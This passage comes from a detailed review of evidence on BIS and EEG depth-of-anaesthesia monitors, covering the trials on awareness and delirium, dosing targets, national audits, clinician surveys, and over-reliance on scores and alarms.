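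One man in B-Aware's BIS group remembered hearing the monitor beep and being unable to move, but the committee recorded this as only possible awareness. It was strict with the routine-care group too. A woman having liver surgery dreamt that aliens had taken over the operation. Staff had been talking about aliens while she was anaesthetised, but the committee also classed hers as a possible case. When the researchers combined definite and possible cases, the groups hardly differed, with 22 in the BIS group and 27 under routine care. Many of the possible cases were dreams with no link to the surgery, so the combined figure is probably too inclusive. But the size of B-Aware's effect clearly depends on which cases the committee counted as definite.

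The timing of the interviews could also have changed the result. The Michigan researchers interviewed each patient once, about a month after surgery. If B-Aware had used only its 30-day interview, it would have missed three cases, all in the routine-care group, because two patients no longer reported what they had described earlier and one had died. The count would have been 2 against 8 in routine care, with a p-value of about 0.11. Another 65 patients, five times the number of confirmed cases, gave no interview, mostly because they were critically ill or had died.

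Small trials have almost no chance of detecting a difference. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* (Kumar, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of 200 patients in India, with no awareness in either group, and concluded that BIS did not reduce awareness compared with careful clinical monitoring. But at a typical awareness rate of 0.2%, a trial of 200 patients has a 67% chance of finding no cases. Even if BIS had tripled the risk to 0.6%, there would have been a 55% chance of no cases among the 100 patients in the BIS group. Finding no cases in 100 patients is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%.

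Kumar and colleagues knew that their trial was too small to study awareness and based its size on gas consumption instead. They wrote that they would have needed about 45,000 patients per group to detect a fall in awareness from 0.2% to 0.02%. That seems to be an error, since a standard formula gives about 7,100, but either number is far more than most hospitals could recruit. Their trial is typical in being too small. Of the 160 trials of drugs and monitors that Messina and colleagues reviewed, 115 recorded no cases of awareness and could not contribute to the pooled results.

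Even a large trial can miss cases of awareness if researchers don't ask patients the right questions. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, a 2026 article on sedatives and awareness, lists a trial with 19,768 patients in which nobody spontaneously reported awareness. The rate usually found by interviews would give 20 to 40 cases in a trial of this size, but the national audit's rate for spontaneous reports would give only one. A count of zero is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence of how many of those patients were aware.

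### What the alarms caught and missed

The two cases of awareness in B-Aware's BIS group involved different failures. One patient was a 64-year-old man having his throat and airways examined. He felt cold metal in his mouth and tried to shout, but could not move. His BIS was 79 to 82 at the time, which correctly indicated a risk of awareness. B-Aware's protocol did not specify alarm limits, and most anaesthetists left the alarms off, which is the monitor's default. The researchers attributed this case to a lack of action rather than a failure of BIS. An audible alarm might have helped, although it would have had to interrupt a procedure already under way.

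The other patient was a 64-year-old woman having heart surgery. She heard the saw cutting through her breastbone, felt some pain, and heard someone ask whether she had had enough anaesthetic. Her BIS was between 55 and 59, inside the recommended range. An alarm set at 60 would not have sounded at that moment, though her score went above 60 for several minutes during the operation.

The researchers tentatively suggested keeping BIS below 55 to prevent such cases. But they also recorded the highest score each patient in the BIS group sustained for at least five minutes, and the median was 55. An alarm at 55 would therefore have sounded for about half of these patients, nearly all of whom were unconscious. If anaesthetists had responded by giving more drug, they would have deepened anaesthesia in hundreds of patients to protect one or two.

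The limit of 60 already produced many false alarms. In B-Aware's BIS group, 650 patients stayed below it throughout, so about 575, or 47%, exceeded it at some point. Two of those 575 were aware, or about 1 in 290. Two cases are too few to show that exceeding 60 was a warning sign. If the score were unrelated to awareness, both aware patients would still have been among the 47% about one time in five.

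That figure may understate BIS's predictive value, because anaesthetists could respond to a high score by giving more drug and so prevent awareness. At the routine-care rate, about 11 patients in the BIS group would have been aware. If all 11 were among the 575 patients whose scores exceeded 60, about 1 in 52 of those patients would have been aware under routine care. The true predictive value probably lies between these two figures. Even at 1 in 52, an anaesthetist would see 51 patients with a harmless high score for each one who would otherwise have been aware.

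In the later trials, the alarms often could not help because the patient's readings were normal. BIS was above 60 in only one of B-Unaware's four definite cases of awareness, while the gas concentration was below 0.7 MAC in three. In BAG-RECALL, five of the nine patients with definite awareness had readings that crossed neither limit. Some people may need more anaesthetic than the usual range provides, and a threshold based on the whole population will miss them.

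Shanks, Avidan and colleagues (2015), in *Alerting thresholds for the prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall*, used the Michigan data to look for a better alert limit for BIS or anaesthetic concentration, but found none. The AUROC was 0.49 for BIS and 0.43 for anaesthetic concentration, so neither measure was better than chance at identifying the patients who were aware. They recommended adapting alerts to the individual patient.

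BIS reduced awareness compared with routine care, even though its alarms seemed unable to distinguish patients who would become aware from those who wouldn't. One possible explanation is that successful alarms later look false, because the anaesthetist sees a high score and gives more drug, and the patient doesn't become aware. The remaining cases of awareness are those the alarm missed or the staff ignored. Another possibility is that the alarm reminds anaesthetists to check the drug supply, whether or not the patient is close to waking. The Michigan page, with its request to check vaporisers and lines, could have helped in this way even if its timing was poor. The trials can't separate these explanations, because no group received reminders at random times.

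### Patients the trials excluded

B-Aware excluded people with traumatic brain injury, memory impairment, psychosis or a known or suspected EEG abnormality such as epilepsy. Mashour and colleagues had similar exclusions and explicitly listed the inherited low-voltage EEG, the trait of the volunteer who scored 40 while awake. In BAG-RECALL, Avidan and colleagues excluded patients with dementia or lasting damage from a stroke. All three trials studied only adults.

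Some of the exclusions had good practical reasons. A patient with dementia, for example, may be unable to give consent or describe an operation a month later. But the exclusions removed many of the patients in whom BIS is known or likely to be misleading, so even a clear benefit in the trials would not show that the usual limit of 60 is safe for a patient with dementia. The trials included older patients, but had far too few cases of awareness to compare age groups.

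### Would prescribed responses have helped?

Berger-Estilita and colleagues argue that several of these trials compared alarms rather than ways of using a monitor. Anaesthetists in the BIS groups had a target and were generally encouraged to give less gas, but they had no standard steps to follow when the score changed. Berger-Estilita and colleagues also object to the comparison group, since anaesthesia machines don't usually come with a low-gas alarm set and many clinicians don't know how to set one. They say that similar results with BIS and gas concentration do not show that EEG monitoring adds nothing, because both measures are imprecise guides to the brain's state.

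They are right about the lack of instructions. The BAG-RECALL protocol describes itself as "a rough guide, not to be prescriptive", and its alarms were meant to alert anaesthetists without restricting them. It also gave the BIS group two aims that can conflict, providing enough anaesthetic and reducing the average dose. An anaesthetist who lightened anaesthesia because BIS was 42 would have been following the protocol, even if the patient needed more drug than most. A trial with a clear sequence of steps, such as checking the drug supply, looking at the EEG and then giving a set extra dose, might have produced a better result.

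However, the gas group had no prescribed steps either. The BIS group in B-Aware also had none, and most alarms were off, yet BIS did well there. The choice of comparison group can therefore explain why BIS succeeded in one trial and not in the others, but the missing instructions can't. Better responses to alarms also wouldn't have helped the five BAG-RECALL patients who crossed neither limit, because there was no alarm to respond to.

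The objection about gas alarms describes ordinary practice better than it defends BIS. If few hospitals set these alarms, B-Aware is the better guide to how BIS monitors would perform in a typical hospital. But the hospital could also teach its staff to set the gas alarm, which would take less training than reading an EEG. None of the five large trials tested whether reading the waveform, as Berger-Estilita and colleagues recommend, works better than following the number. To find out, researchers would have to compare trained EEG readers with a well-run gas alarm, and at current rates of awareness they would need tens of thousands of patients.

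## Randomised trials that used the index as a dosing target

The awareness trials focused mainly on high scores. Other researchers worried that low scores might mean a patient was getting too much anaesthetic, so they ran trials in which anaesthetists used the score, or the EEG it is calculated from, to choose the dose throughout the operation.

An index is useful as an alarm if high scores tend to accompany waking, whatever the reason, but it is useful as a dosing target only if changing the score also changes what happens to the patient. A developer who trained an AI model until its probe score fell would likewise need assurance that lowering the score also changed the model's behaviour.

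### Low scores, deaths and delirium

*Depth of Anesthesia as a Risk Factor for Perioperative Morbidity* traces the concern to a 2005 study by Monk and colleagues, in which each hour with a BIS below 45 was associated with a 24% higher risk of death within a year. The paper also cites a second study with the same result, whose researchers could not tell whether the link was causal or coincidental. In a later pooled analysis of observational studies, mortality was 21% higher after deep anaesthesia. Most of those studies did not report blood pressure, which anaesthetics lower and which can itself affect survival.

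Researchers also linked burst suppression to delirium, which causes confusion, poor attention and sometimes hallucinations. Delirium affects about a quarter of older patients after major surgery and usually passes, but patients who have it are more likely to die or decline mentally later. *Association Between Intraoperative Electroencephalogram Burst Suppression and Postoperative Delirium in Non-cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the odds of delirium were 1.73 times as high in patients with burst suppression (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.90), and 2.69 times as high in studies that adjusted for other risk factors.

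*Electroencephalogram Features of Perioperative Neurocognitive Disorders in Elderly Patients* describes a conflicting result from a study of 105 patients. Those whose thinking later declined had spent less time in burst suppression (35 minutes) than the others (96 minutes).

### How a harmless low score can predict harm

A frail brain may produce a low score at an ordinary dose, and frail patients are also more likely to become delirious or die. An invented example shows how this could link low scores to delirium even if the score had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are frail. At the usual dose, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others have low scores. Delirium affects 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the others, regardless of their scores.

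The low-score group then contains 120 frail patients and 160 others, of whom 48 + 16 = 64 become delirious, or 23%. The remaining group contains 80 frail patients and 640 others, of whom 32 + 64 = 96 become delirious, or 13%. Delirium is nearly twice as common among patients with low scores. But if anaesthetists brought every score into range by giving less drug, 160 patients would still become delirious.

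Some evidence suggests that real patients resemble this example. Lersch and colleagues describe an analysis of 24,000 anaesthetics that linked death within 30 days to a "triple low", meaning a BIS below 45 and a mean blood pressure below 75 mm Hg at a gas dose below 0.8 MAC. Because these patients received little gas, a large dose can't explain their low scores. *The EC90 of remifentanil for blunting cardiovascular responses to head fixation* reports that the researchers who did the analysis thought these patients were unusually sensitive to anaesthetics. It also cites a later study in which an alert for low BIS combined with low blood pressure did not reduce mortality.

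Illness may also explain why, in two analyses of B-Unaware patients, a BIS persistently below 45 predicted poor outcomes after heart surgery but not after other operations. *Using bispectral index and cerebral oximetry to guide hemodynamic therapy* reports the suggestion that low scores in the heart patients reflected poor heart function, illness elsewhere in the body or a complicated operation.

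In a large trial, random assignment gives each group about the same share of frail patients, including those whose frailty researchers haven't measured and so can't adjust for statistically. If one group then has less delirium, the cause is either chance or the difference in treatment.

### CODA and Balanced

CODA, published in 2013, was the first large trial to report a benefit. In *Delirium and cognitive decline after surgery*, Chan and Gin (2014) describe randomising 921 patients aged 65 or over to BIS-guided anaesthesia or routine care during major bowel surgery. The average score was much higher with guidance (53.2) than without (38.6). Guided patients received about 30% less gas or, if given propofol, had an estimated level in the brain about 21% lower. Delirium was less common with guidance (15.6% against 24.1%), as was cognitive decline at three months (10.2% against 14.7%).

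The trial had weaknesses, although its results look strong. *Recent Advances in Preventing and Managing Postoperative Delirium* points out that delirium was a secondary outcome, that staff checked for it only once a day, and that the published report did not describe their training or how much delirium data was missing. Chan and Gin estimate that anaesthetists would have to use the index to guide anaesthesia in 23 patients to prevent one case of cognitive decline, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 391.

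The reduction in cognitive decline also remained after Chan and Gin adjusted for each patient's average BIS. If lighter anaesthesia had protected these patients and BIS had measured depth well, the adjustment should have removed much of this benefit. Either some other part of their care helped, or average BIS was a poor measure of what helped them.

Chan and Gin said that proving causation would require a trial comparing two distinct depths. *Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery* (Short, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports the Balanced trial, which assigned 6,644 patients to a BIS target of 50 or 35. The patients were 60 or older, had serious illnesses, and were having long operations under anaesthetic gas at 73 centres in seven countries. Each anaesthetist chose a blood pressure range before learning the patient's group, to separate any effect of depth from the effect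 of low blood pressure.

Anaesthetists achieved only about half the intended difference in score. The median BIS was 47.2 in the light group and 38.8 in the deep group, a gap of 8.4 points instead of 15, and anaesthetists reported difficulty keeping to the target in half of all cases. The deep group received about 40% more gas (0.88 against 0.62 MAC) for this modest difference in score, as we might expect if the index levels off once patients are unconscious.

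One-year mortality was 6.5% in the light group and 7.2% in the deep group. The hazard ratio, which compares the groups' rates of death over time, was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.07). Short and colleagues concluded that anaesthetists can work safely over a broad range of depths. Galley and Webster objected in a *Lancet* commentary that failing to find a difference does not show that deep anaesthesia is safe. The confidence interval supports their objection, since it includes the 20% reduction in deaths that the trial was designed to detect.

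### The delirium sub-study

*Anaesthetic depth and delirium after major surgery* (Evered, Chan and colleagues, 2021) followed 655 patients from the Balanced trial more closely at eight centres. Delirium affected 19% of the light group and 28% of the deep group. A year later, 9% of the light group and 20% of the deep group had low scores on a short memory and orientation test. These results are the best evidence that the choice of target can matter, because random assignment rules out the explanation that the deep group had frailer brains to begin with.

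Young, Short and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative per-protocol estimates*, offer a reason why the sub-study found a difference when the main trial did not. Most sub-study patients were in China, where anaesthetists kept the two groups 13.6 BIS points apart, compared with at most 7.7 in any other region. Young and colleagues suggest that deep anaesthesia caused delirium, which then caused deaths months later. Their estimates are consistent with this but imprecise. The hazard ratio for death with deep anaesthesia, compared with light, was 0.94 in the first 30 days and 1.21 afterwards, and both confidence intervals include 1.

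Even if the hypothesis is right, something other than the difference in scores may have caused the harm. In the main trial, patients in the deep group had slightly lower blood pressure and more often received drugs to raise it (86% against 77%). Young and colleagues add that the deep group also received more benzodiazepines, sedatives linked to delirium. Because the trial compared two packages of care, it can't show which part of the deep package caused any harm.

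Young and colleagues also found little relation between a patient's average BIS and the dose received. This can happen when anaesthetists adjust the dose to reach a target. Suppose two patients share a target of 40. A resistant patient gets 1.1 MAC and stays at 43, while a sensitive one gets 0.6 MAC and falls to 37. More drug would lower the score in either patient, yet the one with more drug has the higher score. For this reason, some researchers want future trials to randomise patients to doses instead of target scores.

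### ENGAGES and ENGAGES-Canada

Two other trials aimed mainly to reduce burst suppression. ENGAGES (2019) randomised 1,232 patients aged 60 or over at a hospital in St Louis to EEG-guided anaesthesia or usual care. Lersch and colleagues report that the guided group spent 7 minutes in burst suppression, compared with 13 under usual care, and received a gas dose of 0.69 MAC rather than 0.80. The guided group also spent less time with BIS below 40 (32 minutes compared with 60), but delirium did not differ significantly between the groups.

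Mortality soon after surgery was unexpectedly lower in the guided group. *Effect of electroencephalogram guided anaesthesia administration* reports that the gap had nearly closed by one year, when mortality was 9.6% with guidance and 10.3% without.

ENGAGES-Canada repeated the test in 1,140 patients having heart surgery at four hospitals. Anaesthetists in the guided group were to reduce the dose mainly when they saw suppression, and otherwise when the index was below its recommended range. *Electroencephalography-Guided Anesthesia and Delirium in Older Adults After Cardiac Surgery* (Deschamps, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) reports that median suppression time was 4.0 minutes in the guided group and 11.7 minutes in the other group, and that the doses were 0.66 and 0.80 MAC. Delirium affected 102 of 562 guided patients and 103 of 569 others, or 18.1% in each group.

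The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 4.6 percentage points fewer cases with guidance to 4.7 points more. For the patients and change in dose that Deschamps and colleagues studied, this rules out a benefit as large as the 8.5 points in CODA or the 9 points in the Balanced sub-study. The association studies would have led us to expect some improvement from cutting suppression by two thirds.

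Michael Avidan, the senior researcher, concludes more broadly in *Multicenter clinical study supports safety of deep general anesthesia* that higher doses are not toxic to the brain and that anaesthetists can give enough drug without worrying about delirium (Wegorzewska, 2024). But the usual-care patients in both ENGAGES trials received a median of about 0.8 MAC, and most spent little time in suppression. The trials are therefore weak evidence about very high doses, though they are good evidence against reducing a moderate dose to prevent delirium.

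### When guidance has nothing to change

The newest large trial, *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025), randomised 6,982 patients aged 65 or over at 21 Chinese hospitals. One group had BIS-guided anaesthesia with a target of 40 to 60. The other had routine care, with the BIS reading hidden from the anaesthetist. The average score was 47 with guidance and 46 without, and one-year mortality was 10.2% with guidance and 10.0% without.

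This trial can't show whether raising a low score helps, because the scores hardly differed between the groups. It does show that guidance adds little when anaesthetists already choose similar doses without it. In CODA, by contrast, routine care produced an average BIS of 38.6, so guidance could change much more. As in the awareness trials, the monitor's apparent value depends heavily on the care the comparison group receives.

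| Trial | Comparison | Difference on the monitor | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODA | BIS guidance or routine care | BIS 53 and 39 | Delirium 15.6% and 24.1% |
| Balanced | BIS target 50 or 35 | BIS 47 and 39 | One-year deaths 6.5% and 7.2% |
| Balanced delirium sub-study | BIS target 50 or 35 | BIS about 14 points apart | Delirium 19% and 28% |
| ENGAGES | EEG guidance or usual care | Suppression 7 and 13 minutes | No significant difference in delirium |
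| ENGAGES-Canada | EEG guidance or usual care | Suppression 4 and 12 minutes | Delirium 18.1% and 18.1% |
| Chinese trial (2025) | BIS guidance or routine care | BIS 47 and 46 | One-year deaths 10.2% and 10.0% |

Delirium fell in the two comparisons where the average BIS differed by about 14 points. Perhaps only a large change in depth reduces delirium, but differences in the patients or their care could also explain the pattern, because a Hong Kong team ran CODA and most of the sub-study patients were in China. The ENGAGES trials also differed in method, since their anaesthetists were trying to avoid suppression rather than reach a particular score.

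### Less drug, faster recovery and high-risk patients

The trials' most consistent finding is that guidance reduces drug use. It lowered the dose in CODA and both ENGAGES trials, and Chan and Gin reported reductions of 11 to 27% in earlier studies. Lower doses also have drawbacks. In ENGAGES-Canada, almost 60% more patients in the guided group moved during surgery, though no patient in either group reported awareness. In Balanced, 39% of patients received less than 0.7 MAC on average and only one was aware, so low doses may be reasonably safe in older patients when anaesthetists adjust them to the EEG.

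Berger-Estilita and colleagues say that EEG guidance also modestly speeds recovery and discharge, and reduces nausea. But *Postoperative recovery with bispectral index versus anesthetic concentration-guided protocols* (2013), which used patients from B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, found that BIS guidance did not get them ready to leave the recovery unit any sooner than a protocol based on gas concentration. In Balanced, the median stay there was 90 minutes in the light group and 92 in the deep group. The evidence on nausea is mixed. *Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found no reduction with BIS (relative risk 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.28).

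The same meta-analysis pooled delirium results from 3,166 patients and found a relative risk of 0.82 (0.63 to 1.08) with BIS monitoring. This interval is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or none, and results varied considerably between trials. Berger-Estilita and colleagues think the benefit may be concentrated in older or high-risk patients. They cite a Cochrane review and a newer meta-analysis that found less delirium in such groups, and an analysis of older ENGAGES patients with a result in the same direction. The researchers did the ENGAGES analysis after seeing the main results, so it supports running another trial but is weak evidence of benefit.

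A European guideline, *Update of the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care Medicine*, suggests monitoring the EEG, including burst suppression, to reduce delirium. It calls the recommendation weak and bases it on ten observational studies. Among the 81 heart surgery patients in one of these studies, those who became delirious had spent a median of 107 minutes in burst suppression, compared with 44 minutes for the rest. Such studies can help staff decide whom to watch closely after surgery, even if reducing the suppression would not have prevented the delirium.

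## How clinicians use the number: audits, case reports and surveys

In the dosing trials, researchers told anaesthetists which score to aim for. In ordinary practice, anaesthetists decide whether to attach a monitor, when to switch it on and how much to trust it. Audits show how often they use a monitor, but most of what we know about how much they trust it comes from surveys and case reports.

### How the monitors reached operating rooms

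The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved BIS for monitoring the depth of anaesthesia in 1996, according to *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram*. The first companies to sell these monitors marketed them aggressively, often implying that anaesthetists who relied on clinical signs alone could not practise safely. Berger-Estilita and colleagues say that many academics took this as an attack on their expertise, and that their resentment still contributes to scepticism about the monitors. These researchers now make much the same case against relying on clinical signs alone, but on scientific grounds.

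Preventing awareness during surgery became the main selling point. Mashour and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about the problem in 2004. In 2011, WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* described BIS as a device that the FDA had approved to reduce the risk of patients recalling their surgery. A claim to reduce that risk needs stronger evidence than a claim to measure a drug's effect, because it is about what happens to patients.

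The American Society of Anesthesiologists was more cautious. Its 2006 advisory supported brain monitors only for selected patients, and the society also called for large, rigorous trials. Avidan and colleagues wrote in 2009 that hospitals had adopted BIS widely despite conflicting results and weak validation. After BAG-RECALL, Avidan said hospitals should re-examine their decision to adopt it. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* still cited the advisory in October 2026 and treated the index as an aid to clinical judgement.

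In England, NICE recommends depth monitors "as an option" for patients at higher risk of awareness or of excessively deep anaesthesia, and for everyone having fully intravenous anaesthesia. NICE lists older patients as being at higher risk of both problems, and says that muscle relaxants raise the risk of awareness. About half of all patients receive a muscle relaxant, so the option could apply to most people having surgery. Pandit and Cook complained in 2013 that the guidance, first issued in 2012, was vague and gave no rules for responding to a score. The current recommendations require anaesthetists to have training and to understand the monitors' limitations, but still contain no such rules. NICE treats Entropy and Narcotrend as broadly equivalent to BIS, although *Five commercial 'depth of anaesthesia' monitors provide discordant clinical recommendations* later showed how often the devices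 disagree.

The UK's Association of Anaesthetists gives firmer instructions. Its 2021 standard makes a brain monitor part of minimum monitoring when a patient is given both intravenous anaesthesia and a muscle relaxant. Anaesthetists should start the monitor before anaesthesia begins and keep it on until the relaxant has worn off. For patients given anaesthetic gas, they should set an audible alarm for a low end-tidal concentration, such as 0.7 age-adjusted MAC. The Association also suggests a brain monitor if these patients are at high risk. These recommendations fit the awareness trials well, since BIS did no better than a gas alarm, but intravenous anaesthesia has no equivalent alarm.

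Berger-Estilita and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, most guidelines recommended EEG monitoring only in selected settings, if at all. International standards from the World Health Organization and the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists list heart and lung monitors as essential and leave brain monitors optional.

### How many patients have a monitor

In the UK and Ireland audit of awareness reported in 2014, anaesthetists used an EEG monitor in only 2.8% of general anaesthetics. In a later UK audit, they used one in 19.3% of 16,739 cases. Davies and Kane, in *Monitoring and transfer*, attribute the rise mainly to the growth of intravenous anaesthesia. Anaesthetists monitored the EEG in 63% of intravenous cases, up from about 16% in the earlier audit, but in only 4% of cases with gas. Even among patients over 65 having gas, they monitored only 7 or 8%.

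Anaesthetists seem to follow guidelines when the instruction is specific. *Prevention of accidental awareness under general anaesthesia* reports a five-day audit of eight hospitals in southern England in 2021. Anaesthetists used BIS in 81 of 95 cases (85%) that combined intravenous anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant, compared with 23% of such cases nationally in the earlier audit.

In other countries, most figures come from clinicians' own reports. For *A survey of current practices, attitudes and demands of anaesthesiologists*, Zhan, Yi and colleagues (2021) received answers from 4,037 Chinese anaesthetists, about a third of those invited. Only 9% used a depth monitor routinely and 22% never did. In a Jordanian survey, *Perception and practices of depth of anesthesia monitoring*, 6.5% used one routinely. People who answer such surveys may be more interested in monitors than their colleagues,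 so true use could be lower.

### Six monitored patients among 141 reports

Six of the 141 awareness reports in the national audit (4.3%) came from patients with a BIS monitor. If monitors made no difference, we would expect 2.8% of the reports, or about four, to come from monitored patients. Monitored patients therefore seem to have experienced awareness about one and a half times as often as expected.

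Chance alone would produce six or more reports about one time in five. The comparison also ignores how anaesthetists chose whom to monitor. They were most likely to use a monitor where awareness was most common, with intravenous anaesthesia and a muscle relaxant. This combination made up 4% of anaesthetics but 15% of the awareness reports in which the technique was clear.

In the audit's chapter on depth monitors, Pandit and Nimmo break the figures down by technique, which allows a fairer comparison. If monitors had no effect, the expected number of awareness reports from monitored patients would be, for each technique, the total number of reports multiplied by the share of such anaesthetics that used a monitor. The calculation leaves out 23 reports with a mixed or unclear technique.

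| Technique | Awareness reports | Anaesthetics with a monitor | Monitored reports expected | Monitored reports observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas, no muscle relaxant | 7 | 1.1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gas with muscle relaxant | 90 | 3.5% | 3.2 | 3 |
| Intravenous, no muscle relaxant | 3 | 7.8% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Intravenous with muscle relaxant | 18 | 23.4% | 4.2 | 2 |
| All | 118 | | 7.7 | 6 |

The direction has now reversed, with six monitored reports against an expected 7.7. But that difference is compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in risk to a 70% increase. The most promising row, intravenous anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant, has only two monitored reports, and chance would produce two or fewer about one time in six.

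More data of the same kind would not remove two possible biases. Within each technique, anaesthetists may have reserved the monitor for patients who worried them, which would make monitors look less effective than they are. The audit also depended on patients reporting their awareness. Of the five monitored patients whose awareness was certain or probable, only one was distressed at the time. If monitoring makes awareness milder, monitored patients may be less likely to report it, and monitors would then seem to prevent more awareness than they do. Pandit and Nimmo think a milder experience would be a real benefit and worth studying, though five patients are too few to show that monitoring has this effect.

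Zhan and colleagues' survey has a similar weakness, but its result is in the opposite direction. Among anaesthetists who had never used a depth monitor, 62% had had a patient with awareness at some time, compared with 52% of those who had used one. The survey didn't establish whether the aware patients had been monitored, so it can't show that monitors protected anyone.

The audit's monitors may also not have been running at the moment of awareness. One patient remembered events from the start of anaesthesia, probably before anyone had switched the monitor on, and another was probably aware after surgery had ended. Many awareness reports concern these times. Of 136 that Pandit and Nimmo examined, 43 concerned the minutes during or just after induction and 21 concerned the end of the operation, when staff had already turned off the gas. A monitor can't help at those times unless it is on,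 and in the eight-hospital audit, anaesthetists who used BIS started it before induction only about half the time.

Pandit and Nimmo concluded that the audit did not support monitoring every patient. They thought the case for monitoring was strongest in intravenous anaesthesia with a muscle relaxant, mainly because the anaesthetist has so few other ways to judge depth.

### Trusting a score that stays in range

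Over-reliance means acting on a monitor's number, or on the absence of an alarm, when the monitor isn't accurate enough to justify it. Over-reliance on the absence of an alarm is harder to study because there is no alarm or dose change to record.

One patient in the national audit had abdominal surgery with gas at 0.9 MAC and a BIS in the 40s throughout. Nine months later he repeated exactly what the surgeons had said about the position of the incision. The case shows that a reassuring score can be wrong. It doesn't show that anyone relied too much on the score, since the dose was also normal and the anaesthetist could hardly have done better.

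In another case, BIS was below 35 during surgery and below 45 at the end. The anaesthetist had given a muscle relaxant shortly before the operation finished, and about 15 minutes passed before it was safe to reverse the drug. On waking, the patient said, "I wanted to tell you but I couldn't move," but had forgotten this by the next day. The awareness probably occurred during those 15 minutes, when the earlier scores were no longer a guide to the patient's state.

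In the clearest case of delay, reported by Gipson, a patient's BIS kept falling for hours before anyone recognised the seizures. A falling score looks like deeper anaesthesia, so staff have little reason to suspect a problem.

Surveys have measured trust by asking clinicians what they believe about depth monitors. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, 92.5% of respondents agreed that the monitors can prevent awareness, and 68.5% thought they did this better than end-tidal gas monitoring. Only 8.4% saw no difference between the two, although the large trials found none. Yet 22% relied mainly on a depth monitor to judge how deeply a patient was anaesthetised, while 66% relied on the drug dose and vital signs. Many anaesthetists evidently think highly of the monitor without depending on it. None of these surveys measured how often clinicians dismiss a sign of waking because the score is in range.

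Experience is unlikely to correct misplaced trust, because anaesthetists rarely learn that a patient was aware. *Anaesthetists' attitudes towards awareness and depth-of-anaesthesia monitoring* (Myles, Symons and Leslie, 2003) found that about half of the anaesthetists surveyed reported ever having a patient who was aware. Respondents estimated the rate at about 1 in 10,000 in their own practice and 1 in 5,000 in other people's. Interview studies find a rate of 1 or 2 in 1,000.

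### Giving less drug because the score is low

Anaesthetists who followed the index gave about 30% less gas in CODA and 24% less sevoflurane in Kumar and colleagues' small trial. In the Chinese survey, 97% of respondents said they would reduce the dose if the score stayed at 35 or below. Nine anaesthetists in the eight-hospital audit volunteered that they used BIS during gas anaesthesia to give less anaesthetic.

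Depth monitors are often meant to help clinicians give less anaesthetic, and the dosing trials suggest that doing so is usually safe. Clinicians rely on the monitor too much when a low score is their only reason to accept a dose that would otherwise look inadequate.

The national audit has two cases that fit this description. In the first, an elderly patient needed urgent surgery for bleeding after a heart operation. Guided by BIS, the anaesthetist deliberately kept the gas between about 0.4 and 0.6 MAC, and every recorded score was below 60. Blood pressure and heart rate rose as staff positioned the patient, and the anaesthetist gave more drug, but the patient later recalled waking, hearing the conversation and being unable to communicate. In the second, an elderly patient having abdominal surgery received as little as 0.4 MAC of sevoflurane with a strong opioid, and BIS stayed below 55.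 This patient felt some pain and heard people talking while the surgeons closed the wound.

In the first case, the vital signs gave a warning that the recorded scores did not, although anaesthetists have good reason to distrust such signs. BIS may have risen too, but staff wrote it down only at intervals and could have missed a short rise. The patient was bleeding, and a full dose of anaesthetic might have lowered the blood pressure dangerously, so a low dose may have been the right choice even with some risk of awareness.

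Pandit and Nimmo advise particular caution when the score looks adequate but the dose is unexpectedly low or the patient shows signs of waking. They also warn against holding BIS just under 60, where a small fluctuation or a painful moment can push it over the limit. We cannot tell from either case how often low-dose anaesthesia goes wrong, because the audit did not count the patients who had equally low doses and remembered nothing. In the Balanced trial, awareness was very rare even though low doses were common.

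### Chasing artefacts

An artefact is a part of the recording that does not come from the brain. An anaesthetist who mistakes one for a sign of waking may give an unconscious patient more drug. *An example of electrocautery interference on the BIS value during craniotomy*, from one hospital's teaching material, shows a recording from a 58-year-old woman having a brain tumour removed. The surgeon's electric cautery produced several high BIS readings while, in her doctors' judgement, she was already too deeply anaesthetised. Giving her more drug would have been the wrong response, but the example doesn't report whether anyone did.

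Pacemakers and poorly attached electrodes can also raise the score, according to a tutorial from the WFSA, the world federation of anaesthetists' societies. Ketamine can prompt the same mistake, although its effect reflects a real change in brain activity rather than an artefact.

In Zhan and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents said interference limited their use of monitors, but 95% also agreed that they would give more anaesthetic if the score stayed at 65 or above. The question didn't specify a cause for the high score, and many would presumably check for one first. We can only guess from such answers and from single cases how often anaesthetists actually change a dose because of an artefact.

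Some clinicians may misread even an accurate score. Knudsen and Lindberg (2026), in *Opinions and Use of Depth of Anaesthesia Assessment Methods*, asked 79 Swedish nurse anaesthetists what they would do at particular scores. At 50, the middle of the BIS range for surgery, six in ten would give more anaesthetic. At 15, where the brain is mostly silent, nine in ten would give less, but two people would give more. The survey was small and the questions described no patient. Some respondents must also have agreed with more than one course of action, since almost two in ten would keep the dose the same at 15. The result at 50 is still worrying because it suggests that a score in range may not reassure people who don't know the range.

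### Leaving alarms off, or not acting on them

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake to over-reliance and ignore an alarm. In the best-documented case, a patient in the B-Aware trial was awake at a BIS of 79 to 82 and nobody acted, although most alarms in that trial were off by default.

Default settings matter in ordinary practice too. In the eight-hospital audit, 76% of anaesthetists said they rarely changed the alarm settings on their anaesthesia machines, although 79% felt at least fairly confident that they could. An alarm for low gas concentration was on in 47% of gas cases, with use ranging from 0 to 97% between hospitals. One hospital had changed the default on its machines after finding poor use in a pilot audit, and its use was high by the main audit. One hospital's result doesn't prove that the new default was responsible, but that is a plausible explanation, and the change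 would be easy to try elsewhere.

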